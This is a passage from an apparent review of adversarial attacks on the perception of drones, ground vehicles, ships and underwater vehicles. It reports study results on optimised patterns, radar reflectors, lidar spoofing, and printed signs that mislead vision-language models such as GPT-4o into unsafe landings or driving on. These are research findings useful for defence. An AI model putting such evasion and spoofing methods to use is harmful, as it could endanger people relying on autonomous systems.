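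When the attacker had full knowledge of the tracker, the full version brought the drone within half a metre in every run, but an experimenter carried the drone forward, rather than flying it, until the box regained its original size. The study also reports that every run with this version ended within 9 metres, which is less impressive because starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres and some runs began inside that limit.

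Xie and colleagues filmed the umbrellas with a high-resolution phone camera to find the attack's range. The attack worked well up to about 20 metres and might reach 30 or 40. This range is close to the limit in the Jeep flights, although the cameras, patterns and models all differed.

These results are evidence that a printed pattern can change where a real drone flies, even when the attacker doesn't know its software. They don't contradict RAND's conclusion about hiding, because the umbrella works only while the drone keeps tracking. The military use is also narrow, because a soldier might want to pull a surveillance drone into net range but not one that carries explosives.

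### Patterns added inside the camera system

Distance no longer matters if the attacker can alter the video itself. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf tested this at TNO, a Dutch research institute, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024). They used footage of nine vehicles, including a Soviet T-72 tank, a self-propelled gun, a pickup truck and an SUV, each driving in a circle 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the cameras.

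They added the same faint pattern to every frame. It changed no brightness value by more than 8 steps out of 255, and they judged that an untrained viewer wouldn't notice it. They had full knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLO, and optimised the pattern on only two of the vehicles, an armoured troop carrier and the SUV. The table gives results for the other seven. Mean average precision measures how well the detector labels objects and places boxes around them, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

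| Camera | Precision without the pattern | Precision with it | Average loss per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 0.62 | 0.02 | 97% |
| Infrared, night | 0.63 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Visible light, day | 0.70 | 0.19 | 75% |

The median loss was 97% for daytime infrared, 89% at night and 78% in visible light. Only the daytime infrared result matches the paper's headline figure of a median loss above 95%.

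In another test, they optimised a pattern on vehicles at 1,500 metres and applied it at seven other distances. The abstract again gives a median loss above 95%, but the median of the paper's figures for the individual distances is about 90%. The loss at 4,500 metres was 100%, which means little because the detector scored only 0.10 there even without an attack.

In the distance test, the optimised pattern lowered precision by 89%. Random noise of the same strength lowered it by less than 1%, and the same pattern with its values shuffled lowered it by 16%, so most of the effect came from the arrangement of the values.

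The patterns were much weaker when van Lier and colleagues tested them with another type of camera or at another time of day. Patterns made for daytime infrared reduced precision by 39% at night and by 29% in visible light. The visible-light pattern reduced it by only 7% and 2% in the two infrared cases. Each case had its own detector, so these drops reflect changes in both the images and the detector weights. The footage doesn't include rain or haze, so the effect of those conditions wasn't tested.

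This pattern covers the whole frame at any distance, so none of this weakens RAND's premise about distance for painted or printed patterns. To use the pattern, an attacker needs access to the camera or its video stream, for example through an insider, a software update or a maintenance visit. Van Lier and colleagues consider a successful attack unlikely because military systems have several layers of security.

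Zhang and colleagues excluded attacks of this kind, partly because an intruder could do something more destructive. That reasoning may underrate the value of going unnoticed, although the attack does leave traces. Van Lier and colleagues point out that the pattern's fine detail could make compressed video files larger, and that an operator may become suspicious if the detector stops reporting even ordinary cars and people.

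### Radar reflectors and retraining

RAND's evidence on retraining comes from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground by combining echoes collected along an aircraft's path and works at night. Metal objects with right angles appear bright in these pictures. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates that meet at right angles, sends the radar pulse straight back. A reflector one foot (30 centimetres) wide can return as much energy as an object with a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, enough to obscure things nearby.

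Zhang and colleagues simulated such reflectors. They took radar images of ten types of military vehicle, pasted into larger scenes, and trained a detector to find and identify the vehicles. They then added the calculated reflection of a one-foot reflector:

| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
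| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Retraining removed almost all the loss. Zhang and colleagues add that a cluster of reflectors attracts attention. Simple software can find the bright spots without AI, and the searcher can then send a camera to look. They conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide a vehicle.

The retraining result is narrower than the general premise, because the network learned to recognise vehicles with a reflector in the centre and was tested on the same arrangement. The test doesn't show what would happen if the opponent moved the reflectors or used three instead of one. The researchers expect that larger reflectors, or several together, could cover a vehicle's image completely. Retraining would not help then, because the picture would no longer contain the vehicle.

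An attacker using reflectors can also vary little besides their number and position, whereas someone designing a printed pattern can choose thousands of values. Retraining on one pattern teaches the network about that pattern and perhaps similar ones, but an attacker who obtains the new weights can search for a pattern that crosses the new decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues claim only that a model is easy to protect against a specific example after somebody detects it. This claim is reasonable, but it means that retraining gives no protection against an attack until it has been detected.

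### When simpler deception is enough

Zhang and colleagues directly compared optimised and crude attacks in only one experiment, which used sound. Speaker-recognition software identified the voice in 82% of Mandarin recordings. A well-known adversarial attack, which adds barely audible static, reduced this to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate to 32%. According to the researchers, even a 10% cut in the sampling rate significantly harmed recognition, although listeners couldn't hear the difference.

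The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the adversarial attack was designed to fool software that transcribes speech, and the researchers used it against software that recognises speakers. It was also the hardest attack to detect afterwards, while the crude changes were easy to tell apart from normal recordings. The experiment still supports their view that an armed force would usually try the cheap method before hiring a machine-learning team.

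An attacker faces a similar choice with radar. A transmitter can add noise or false objects to a radar picture that mislead people as well as software. Zhang and colleagues argue that an opponent who can do this has no reason to settle for a disturbance that misleads only a neural network.

Photographs in 2023 showed car tyres on the wings of aircraft at Russian airfields. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US Central Command, described this a year later as a classic example of concealment, because the tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to identify the object as a plane. Russian forces have also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at their bases as decoys.

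The premise is probably correct, but it doesn't make a drone more reliable. If tyres or plastic sheets are enough to defeat a detector, the drone fails its mission just as it would against an optimised pattern, and more opponents can afford the attack.

### The striped trucks of 2026

In 2026, photographs began to circulate of Russian military trucks painted with bold black and white stripes. Some had stripes on their wheels and tyres too, according to Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems*. A later picture showed a truck with swirls instead. The paint resembles the dazzle camouflage that Allied navies used in the First World War, which made it hard for submarine commanders to judge a ship's speed and direction.

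The trucks appeared while Ukraine was attacking Russian supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front, often with the Hornet, an American-made drone that costs about 5,000 dollars. *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian report from Vesti.bg that draws on The Telegraph, reports that monitors located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May and that the Hornet's software was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment.

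Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that dazzling patterns would certainly affect a detector if its training data didn't include them. He pointed out that developers deliberately keep military detectors narrow. A model trained on military buses, for example, shouldn't classify school buses as military. A detector that accepts only familiar colours and markings is therefore safer for civilians but easier to evade with paint.

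Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training images. He expects the benefit to be brief. Ukraine would need to retrain its software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and Russia could then change the paint and start the cycle again. The swirls may be an early sign of this cycle.

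Ukrainian analysts quoted in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* disagree, arguing that dazzle paint makes practically no sense against drones because it was meant to confuse optical rangefinders on ships, while machine vision works on completely different principles. That history helps explain why navies used the paint, but it doesn't settle how the paint affects a neural network. The analysts' objection also doesn't address Humphreys and De Cubber's claim, which is that the network has never encountered a striped truck, not that the stripes disguise the truck's speed or direction.

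None of these news reports gives a measured effect. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to give specifics. Brave1 also said that Ukraine was adapting faster, according to an Economist article published in Spanish translation by Infobae. Brave1 has an obvious interest in saying so, whether or not the paint works.

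Counting destroyed trucks wouldn't easily settle the question either. Suppose 10% of the trucks on the road are striped and the stripes halve the chance of a hit. Out of 130 strikes, about 7 would then be on striped trucks, compared with 13 if the paint had no effect. Even with no effect, a count of 7 or lower would occur by chance in about one month out of twenty. Outsiders also don't know how many trucks are striped, and no videos appear online of trucks that the software overlooked. It would be easier to film the same truck in green and in stripes from the same positions and run the footage through the detector, but it has to be the detector that Ukraine uses.

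### Unfamiliar paint and optimised patterns

Stripes chosen by eye work differently from an optimised pattern, if they work at all. Whoever painted the trucks changed their appearance greatly, but without using the detection model or a substitute to guide the design. The stripes may lower the detector's score, leave it much the same or even raise it, for example if they sharpen the outline of the cab and the detector relies on that outline.

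In the TNO study, the shuffled pattern did less than a fifth of the damage that the same values did in their original order, which shows how much the guidance can matter. But that pattern was very faint, and stripes change the brightness of a dark green truck by far more than eight steps. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that just any unusual pattern will work, but it is not evidence that stripes fail.

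If the stripes do have an effect, it could be quite stable. If each stripe is half a metre wide, the 60-degree camera described earlier can tell the stripes apart up to about 280 metres away, and a 6-degree zoom extends this to about 3 kilometres. Further away, the truck blurs into an even grey, which is still not the usual green. The effect also doesn't depend on one set of weights, because any detector trained only on green trucks has the same gap in its training data. The painter therefore needs to know almost nothing about the software.

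This is also why the advantage may disappear quickly. Once enough striped trucks appear in the training data, a retrained model will associate the paint with Russian trucks. Painters would then have to guess at another design, whereas an attacker using optimised patterns could compute a new one if they obtained the retrained model's weights.

### Operators and thermal cameras

Painted stripes don't fool people, who still choose the targets for most drones. Brave1 told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. With the Hornet, software may flag an object, but the operator selects it before the drone flies the attack by itself. Defence Express, a Ukrainian publication quoted by Vesti.bg, expects the paint to have little effect, except perhaps a psychological one, once an operator has the truck in view. Business Standard reports that high-contrast stripes may even make a truck easier to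 spot, especially in open country.

The paint could still matter before the operator looks. If one person supervises several drones, they depend on the software to flag trucks and may miss any it doesn't flag. The paint probably matters less after the operator has selected a truck. The trackers in Xie and colleagues' study use the first image of the selected object as their reference, so they don't need to recognise it as a truck. If the Hornet's tracker works in a similar way, bold stripes might help it keep following the truck.

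Thermal cameras record heat, so paint may have little effect on them. Defence Express notes that an operator with a thermal camera might not notice the stripes. Black stripes can get warmer than white ones in strong sun, so a faint pattern could appear by day, but at night a hot engine would stand out whatever the paint. A detector trained on thermal images would therefore probably handle this paint better than one retrained on stripes. It would cost more, though, and thermal images have their own weaknesses, as the TNO infrared results show.

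### Drones that read signs

Some experimental drones use a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. Because the model can read text in the picture, an attacker can try to mislead it by putting up a sign. *CHAI* (2025) describes tests of this attack on two such models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5.

In one task, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing. In another, it had to find a particular police car, and the attacker put a misleading label on a civilian one. The table gives the share of pictures for which the model chose the attacker's answer. The researchers had not used any of these pictures when they designed the signs.

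| Task | Model | Without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | GPT-4o | 0% | 71% |
| Choosing a roof | InternVL2.5 | 22% | 52% |
| Finding the police car | GPT-4o | 0% | 91% |
| Finding the police car | InternVL2.5 | 15% | 67% |

InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's answer fairly often even without a sign, so the sign accounts for only part of its failures. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to its better reading of text, which would mean that a more capable model can be easier to mislead.

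They also simulated complete landings in a virtual city, with changing light and a shaking camera. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the safe roof. When a sign on the dangerous roof declared it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. As with printed patterns, designing a sign for several pictures made the attack more stable. Signs designed for a single picture did better on that picture (84%, against 73% for signs designed for several), but on new pictures their success rate fell to 48%, while signs designed for several pictures stayed at 71%.

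The physical trial used a small wheeled robot, and no real drone flew in any of these tests. The robot should have stopped for an obstacle. With a printed sign present, GPT-4o output an instruction to continue in 88% to 93% of cases, depending on the sign's position, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL2.5 did so in 42% to 54% of cases with a sign and 17% without. In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the risk of a collision but still recommended driving on because the sign suggested it was safe.

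These attacks required no access to the models' weights, which weakens RAND's premise about what attackers must know for this type of system. But the attackers knew which model they faced, could test signs on it beforehand, and used the wording of its instructions. An army couldn't test signs on an enemy drone's model or use the wording of its instructions, although it could practise on a public model if it suspected the drone used one.

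Signs also work only within a limited distance. If a model needs letters ten pixels tall, letters one metre high are readable from about 55 metres with the wide-angle camera and about 600 metres with the zoom. That may be enough for a drone looking for a place to land. Ordinary detectors don't follow written instructions, but the danger would grow if armed forces let vision-language models control where a drone flies or what it follows, particularly on flights where nobody is watching the video.

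## Ground vehicles, ships and underwater vehicles

Most of the evidence on attacks against ground vehicles comes from ordinary cars on paved roads. Of the 237 papers that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed, only 17 both deal specifically with attacks on autonomous systems and date from 2020 or later. Yan and Yin list the driving tasks that adversarial examples threaten: reading traffic signs, detecting vehicles, predicting where they will go, interpreting lidar, finding lanes, and building a map while tracking the car's position on it. A robot carrying ammunition across a field has no signs or lanes to follow, but it may have to perform the other tasks.

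### Stop signs in fog and behind ambulances

A car that detects a stop sign too late will run it even if nobody has tampered with the sign. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a NIST study by Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), examined how late detection can get. The researchers drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 miles an hour (48 km/h) and ran five current detectors on its camera images. They varied cloud, rain, fog and the position of the sun, and put objects in front of the sign, testing 972 combinations in a first set and 1,056 in a second, harsher one.

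They calculate the distance a car needs to stop as

distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. With a reaction time of one second, a car at 30 miles an hour needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Vassilev and colleagues count an approach as safe if the average confidence of the five detectors reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign and then stays there. This is a strict criterion. A detector that scores below 0.2 counts as zero, so if one of the five misses the sign, the other four have to average 0.94.

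These are some of the worst cases:

| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | 0 | 13.6 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | Near 0 | 12.6 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | Near 0 | 11–12 m |
| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | 8 m |
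| Clear day, sign with altered contrast, texture and colour | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Thick fog and low sun, same altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

A car that notices the sign at 13.6 metres and takes a second to react travels 13.4 metres before braking, so it passes the sign at almost full speed. In the four ambulance cases, bad weather shortened the detection distance by only one or two metres, so the ambulance evidently caused most of the reduction, presumably by blocking the view until the car was close. Across the whole study, fog and low light were the most harmful kinds of weather, and they cut confidence in the altered sign from 0.40 to 0.02 at the stopping distance. Fog lowers confidence in ordinary signs too, so the alteration isn't responsible for all of that loss.

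The results for rain are probably too favourable. The researchers used the dry-road stopping distance in every scenario, although their own formula gives about twice that distance for a wet road.

Most of the road conditions that Vassilev and colleagues call "adversarial" are ordinary obstructions, such as an ambulance, a bush, a pole or a pedestrian. The second set also includes graffiti and a patch, which the researchers took from earlier attack papers instead of optimising new patterns against the five detectors. The study therefore mainly shows how far perception degrades without a skilled attacker. An opponent can exploit the same weakness by parking a vehicle in front of whatever they want to hide.

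The researchers also made two drives with a real car and a human driver, while a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 10 miles an hour, confidence stayed above 0.75 from about 28 metres to 12 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres. It recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 miles an hour, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was closer than its stopping distance of 19 metres. Because they agreed almost perfectly that there was no sign, a monitor that detects disagreement between models would not have raised an alarm.

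Two drives are too few to establish how often this happens, and the study covers only stop signs. The stopping formula suggests that late detection matters less to slow military robots. At 10 km/h on a loose surface with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a robot needs less than 4 metres to stop, so it can stop in time even if it detects an obstacle only 8 metres away. A truck in an automated convoy at 50 km/h could not stop within that distance.

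### Altered signs and commercial cars

An attacker usually can't inspect a production car's software. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) nevertheless reported altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such attacks work on cars more generally. They borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, but don't say which model produced which result.

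They reproduced three published methods for using stickers to hide a sign from a detector, one of them from Eykholt's group. They designed the stickers against two openly available detectors, as substitutes for the cars' own, and hoped that the attack would transfer to the cars. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Not every car recognises both, so they had 30 combinations of car, sign, method and substitute detector, and they drove past the sign three times for each.

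The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the same car. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

Those earlier figures didn't even predict which method would work best. The method with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed against all four cars, although its inventors had fooled an unnamed commercial vehicle with it. The method from Eykholt's group had a reported rate of only 18.9% but produced one of the two successes.

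Three runs are too few to measure the success rate of any single combination precisely. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely transfer to these cars.

The researchers also found that three of the four cars keep signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. The three cars still reacted as if the sign were there, whereas an ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds.

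This memory makes hiding a sign harder and inventing one easier. Suppose that a car has m separate chances to memorise a sign on its way towards it, and an attack succeeds with probability f each time. If the chances are independent,

P(sign stays hidden) = fᵐ and P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With f = 50% and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign in 3% of approaches but makes a false one appear in 97%. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to success rates that they had measured at different distances. These results are for hiding a stop sign from a detector that the attacker knows completely:

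| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| Method from Eykholt's group | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The stickers from Eykholt's group worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the car had time to store the sign in memory. When Wang and colleagues transferred the SIB attack to other detectors, its estimated success rate at hiding a sign was 12%, while the version that creates a false sign reached 64%.

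These estimates treat successes at different distances as independent, so they are too low if failures cluster, as in the drone example. Memory also can't fully explain why the cars were so hard to fool. The one car without memory recognised the stop sign in all 18 attacked runs, while the car that missed signs has memory. The stickers probably didn't fool most of the cars' models in the first place.

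The cars drove at only 5 miles an hour for safety, which favoured the defender. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles an hour. If it needs one second to memorise a sign and the attack has a 90% chance of succeeding in each second, the sign stays hidden in 9% of slow approaches and 67% of fast ones. The tests all took place on a car park roof on sunny afternoons, so they don't show whether the two successful patterns would work in rain or at dusk.

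A military ground robot could use the same kind of memory to keep track of rocks, ditches and parked vehicles. Such robots move slowly, so they would have many chances to notice a fixed object before reaching it. But a remembered position is of little use once a parked truck drives away. The robot would also remember false obstacles, so an opponent trying to delay a supply robot may do better with a pattern that looks like an obstacle than with one that hides a real one.

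### False lidar echoes

A lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to travel out and back, so an echo that arrives 67 nanoseconds early puts a point 10 metres too close. An attacker who fires a laser at the sensor can create a false object by timing the pulses to match the direction in which the lidar is scanning at that moment. The attacker can also remove a real object by flooding the sensor with rapid pulses that overwrite the genuine echoes, which requires much less precise timing.

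False lidar points alone don't necessarily produce a false object. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes attempts to replay spoofed pulses to Apollo, Baidu's driving software. None of them made Apollo report an obstacle, because the spoofed points were far fewer than a real car returns and covered a much narrower angle. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a survey by Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, reports that an attack with points arranged to fool the neural network created a false vehicle 5 metres ahead of the car with a 75% success rate.

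Hitting a moving lidar with a laser is difficult because the sensor is small and the laser has to stay on it for several scans in a row. Until recently, no physical test had involved a vehicle approaching at more than 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside device that uses an infrared camera to detect the lidar's light and turns to follow the sensor. The infrared camera could find the sensor from more than 100 metres away, compared with about 5 metres for an ordinary camera.

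The device could aim from 110 metres away at a car driving at 60 km/h. It hid objects with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away. By the NIST formula, a car at that speed needs about 36 metres to stop on a dry road, including one second to react, so it could not stop in time for an obstacle that reappeared at 20 metres.

Many newer lidars mark their own pulses, apparently by the interval between two consecutive ones, and ignore echoes that don't match. Sato and colleagues overcame this by firing so rapidly that some pulses matched by chance. They knew the lidar's scan pattern, so they could let the laser cool while the sensor pointed elsewhere. This version succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away, just outside the stopping distance, so a car that recovered its view at that point could still brake in time.

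The fast runs tested the sensor while a person drove. In a separate test, a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, a widely used open-source driving program, failed to detect a mock-up of a parked car and hit it. That test ran at only 5 km/h, at night on a closed private road, according to the project page by Sato and colleagues. Together, the tests make an attack at road speed plausible, but neither shows an attack causing a crash at that speed.

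Other sensors on the vehicle may also prevent the crash. In the analysis of lidar attacks in *SoK* (2025), removing an object from the lidar data leads to a collision provided that lidar dominates the combined sensor estimate, the attack is almost continuous and the object is close. A vehicle that gives its camera or radar enough weight might still stop.

Some attacks don't require precise aim. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes electromagnetic interference that disturbs the lidar's electronics. The interference hid objects from a moving vehicle more than 80% of the time, but the vehicle drove at less than 10 km/h and the attacker had to get within 4 metres. An attacker can also leave a specially shaped object on the road. Modas and colleagues report that one such object went undetected 71% of the time when its designers had full knowledge of the detector. Without that knowledge, success rates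 were low in a real setting.

### Dust, grass and ditches

Off road, a ground vehicle must determine which surfaces will bear its weight. It must distinguish grass that bends from a rock hidden behind it, and find ditches, deep mud and water, often through dust thrown up by the vehicle in front. Ditches are especially difficult because, from a sensor at height h, a ditch of width w at distance R spans a vertical angle of only about h·w/R². For a sensor 1 metre above the ground, a 1-metre-wide ditch at 20 metres spans 0.14 degrees, while a 1-metre-high rock at the same distance spans almost 3 degrees. If the lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart, the ditch can fall between two of them until the vehicle is within about 12 metres.

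The effect of a lidar attack that removes points depends on how the robot's software treats a gap in the echoes. If the software treats the gap as free space, the robot drives into the obstacle that the attack has hidden. If it treats the gap as a possible ditch, the robot stops. Stopping is usually safer on a test site, but at the front it can leave the robot in the open within range of enemy drones.

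Dust may help an attacker spoof a lidar, because the sensor's own pulse crosses the dust twice, out and back, while the attacker's pulse crosses it only once. If both pass through the same amount of dust on each crossing and 30% of the light gets through each time, the real echo falls to 9% of its strength in clear air and the false one to 30%. This makes the false signal more than three times stronger relative to the real one, though the attacker must still be able to find the sensor.

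Rough ground makes it harder to aim a spoofer at a vehicle's lidar. Sato and colleagues assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height, and their device turns only from side to side. On a robot that pitches over ruts and climbs banks, the lidar would also move up and down, so the spoofer would need to tilt as well as turn. Trees and bushes can also block the beam.

Low speed removes one of the main limits on older attacks. Modas and colleagues note that attacks on radar and ultrasonic sensors worked only on slowly moving vehicles. This limit helps protect a car on a motorway, but not a supply robot at walking pace. A range of 4 metres is also less limiting on a narrow forest track, where an attacker can hide a device beside the path. The attacker would have to place it there beforehand and know which sensor to expect.

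Attackers may prefer to target navigation rather than obstacle detection. When satellite signals are jammed, a vehicle can estimate its position by matching each lidar scan to earlier ones. In experiments, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres in three widely used programs that do this. An error that large puts a car in the wrong lane, and it could send a vehicle off a cleared path through a minefield and onto a mine. Open fields have fewer distinctive shapes to match than streets do, so genuine echoes would probably be less effective at correcting a false position there.

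Dust weakens painted patterns much as fog does, and mud and vegetation cover parts of them. Attack success rates measured in car parks and on paved roads are therefore poor estimates of those in a field, although the neural network has the same weakness in both settings.

### Glare, swell and radar clutter

A surface vessel has to detect ships, small boats, buoys, floating debris and people in the water. It also has to estimate where other vessels are heading, because the rules on who gives way depend on their direction. Cameras provide detail at short range, and radar covers longer distances and works in darkness.

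Sunlight on waves produces thousands of bright spots that move from frame to frame. Spray is more persistent, because a drop on the lens blurs the same part of every image until it runs off or a wiper removes it. In that time, the tracker may lose a target behind the drop.

The vessel's own motion also shifts the image. With the 640-pixel camera and 60-degree view used earlier, a pitch of 5 degrees moves the horizon by 48 pixels. Detection may still work if the training images included tilted horizons, but measuring distance with one camera becomes very uncertain. One common method calculates distance from the angle between the horizon and the point where the other boat meets the water. For a camera 3 metres above the sea and a boat 500 metres away, that angle corresponds to little more than three pixels. If the lower edge of the detector's box shifts by one pixel, the calculated distance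 becomes about 385 or 715 metres, depending on the direction of the shift.

An attack could therefore be dangerous without hiding the boat. A pattern along the waterline that moved the box's lower edge up by one pixel would make the boat appear more than 200 metres farther away than it is. Waves could produce the same error by chance, but their errors vary and tend to average out over several seconds, while an error caused by a fixed pattern might persist.

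A swell can hide a small boat for a few seconds at a time, so a tracker at sea has to keep a target it no longer detects for longer than the 30 frames in the drone example, perhaps for 10 seconds. Brief hiding attacks are then less effective, because the predicted track continues through them. However, a false boat also stays in the vessel's plans for 10 seconds after the last false detection, which is long enough to trigger an unnecessary turn.

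Ships have more room for patterns than trucks do. If a pattern has to be 10 pixels high, one that fills a 3-metre-high hull could work at up to about 165 metres with the wide-angle camera, or up to about 1.8 kilometres with the 6-degree zoom. An explosive boat moving at 15 metres a second covers the shorter distance in 11 seconds. The pattern has to keep working when the paint is wet, when there is spray, and when waves repeatedly cover its lower part. The experiments with road signs tested none of these conditions.

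Paint does not affect radar, but waves produce echoes known as sea clutter. A fixed detection threshold would produce constant false alarms in rough water, so marine radars commonly compare the echo from each small area with those from its neighbours. For example, a radar might report an object when its echo is at least 20 times as strong as the average in the 16 neighbouring areas. If ordinary clutter has a strength of 1, a boat with an echo of 100 is well above the threshold of 20.

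If someone floats a metal reflector with an echo of 200 in one of those neighbouring areas, the average rises to 13.4 and the threshold to 269, so the radar no longer reports the boat. The boat raises the threshold at the reflector only to 144, so the radar reports the reflector and the vessel tracks it instead of the boat.

This deception targets a hand-written rule, so the attacker doesn't need a neural network's weights. It can also be very stable, because a corner reflector returns the radar pulse over a wide range of angles and works in rain or darkness. Radar designers have countermeasures, such as ignoring the strongest neighbours when averaging, but these usually make the radar somewhat less sensitive or less reliable at the edges of rough patches. A learned detector that examines the whole radar picture might recognise two objects, but it would have the weaknesses of learned models.

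### Sonar, echoes and scarce data

Underwater vehicles mostly sense their surroundings through sound, because light rarely carries more than a few tens of metres in seawater and radar hardly works. A mine-hunting vehicle sends out sound pulses and builds an image of the seabed from the echoes. Other systems only listen, using a neural network to identify a ship or submarine from the frequencies of its engine and propeller noise.

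Sound reaches an underwater vehicle by several paths. If a source and the vehicle's receiver are both 20 metres deep and 500 metres apart, sound that bounces off the surface travels 1.6 metres farther than the direct sound. Reflection at the surface also turns pressure peaks into troughs, so sound from the two paths largely cancels at about 940 hertz and its multiples. If the vehicle moves 50 metres closer, the first cancelled frequency drops to about 845 hertz. Seabed reflections and layers of different temperature complicate the real pattern further.

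Water weakens some parts of an adversarial sound played from a ship's loudspeaker and strengthens others, and the mixture changes as the vehicle moves. A perturbation added to a digital recording doesn't undergo these changes, so a digital test alone can't show that an acoustic attack works at sea. Expectation over transformation should help here too, if the attacker averages over many simulated depths, distances and seabeds. The resulting sound would probably have to be louder than one designed for a single path, which would make it easier for anyone listening to notice.

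Changing sound paths are a problem for the defender too. A classifier that learned the sound of a ship in a shallow harbour may not recognise it in deep water, where different frequencies are lost. Armed forces also keep many of their recordings secret, and collecting new ones takes ships, crews and good weather. If a mine detector finds 48 of only 50 test mines, its measured success rate is 96%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%. A test this small could fail to detect a moderate drop in performance under attack.

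Scarce data also hinders the attacker, who needs recordings to train a substitute model. But if both sides train on the same few public collections, their models may be more alike than if they had used separate data, and attacks may transfer more easily.

Sonar also gives the vehicle fewer chances to correct a mistake. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so an echo from 500 metres away takes two thirds of a second to return. If the sonar waits for each echo before sending the next pulse, it takes 90 readings a minute, compared with 1,800 frames from a camera. An attack with an independent 99% chance of fooling each reading or frame has a 40% chance of fooling the sonar for a whole minute, but practically no chance of fooling the camera for that long.

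Someone creating a false echo also needs much less power than the sonar. The sonar's pulse spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, but a transmitter at the target's position has to cover only the return journey. At 500 metres, it needs roughly 1/250,000 of the sonar's power to imitate the echo of a solid sphere 4 metres across, ignoring absorption by the water. It still has to copy the pulse convincingly and send it at the right time.

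A printed pattern has practically no effect on the detection of mines by sonar, because sonar responds to shape and material. An attacker would have to change the mine's casing or place other objects around it. In a sonar image, a mine on the seabed usually appears as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it, and the shadow reveals much of the mine's shape. The shadow depends on where the vehicle passes. If the sonar is 10 metres above the seabed, a mine half a metre high casts a 2.6-metre shadow at a horizontal distance of 50 metres, but only a 1-metre shadow at 20 metres.

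A shape that misleads the network on one pass may therefore not mislead it on another. But a survey vehicle that images the seabed strip by strip may get only one picture of each mine, made up of about ten consecutive pulses, leaving no later frames to correct an error. A second pass from another direction would test whether the shape still misleads the network, but would roughly double the survey time. A second pass along the same line would mostly repeat the first picture and the network's mistake.

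## Perception models that resist attack under noise

Looking at a target again helps little if the network repeats its mistake, so many engineers change the network or the image it receives. Researchers have mostly tested these defences on photographs of everyday objects, road signs and pedestrians, and often against faint changes to every pixel rather than painted patterns. The results therefore do not apply directly to a drone looking in the rain for a truck painted with such a pattern.

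### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. It replaces the ordinary training objective with

min over θ:  E[ max over δ: L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],  with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss and y is the correct label. To attack each training image, the software searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), typically with ten steps of projected gradient descent. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and computes new attacks against the new weights.

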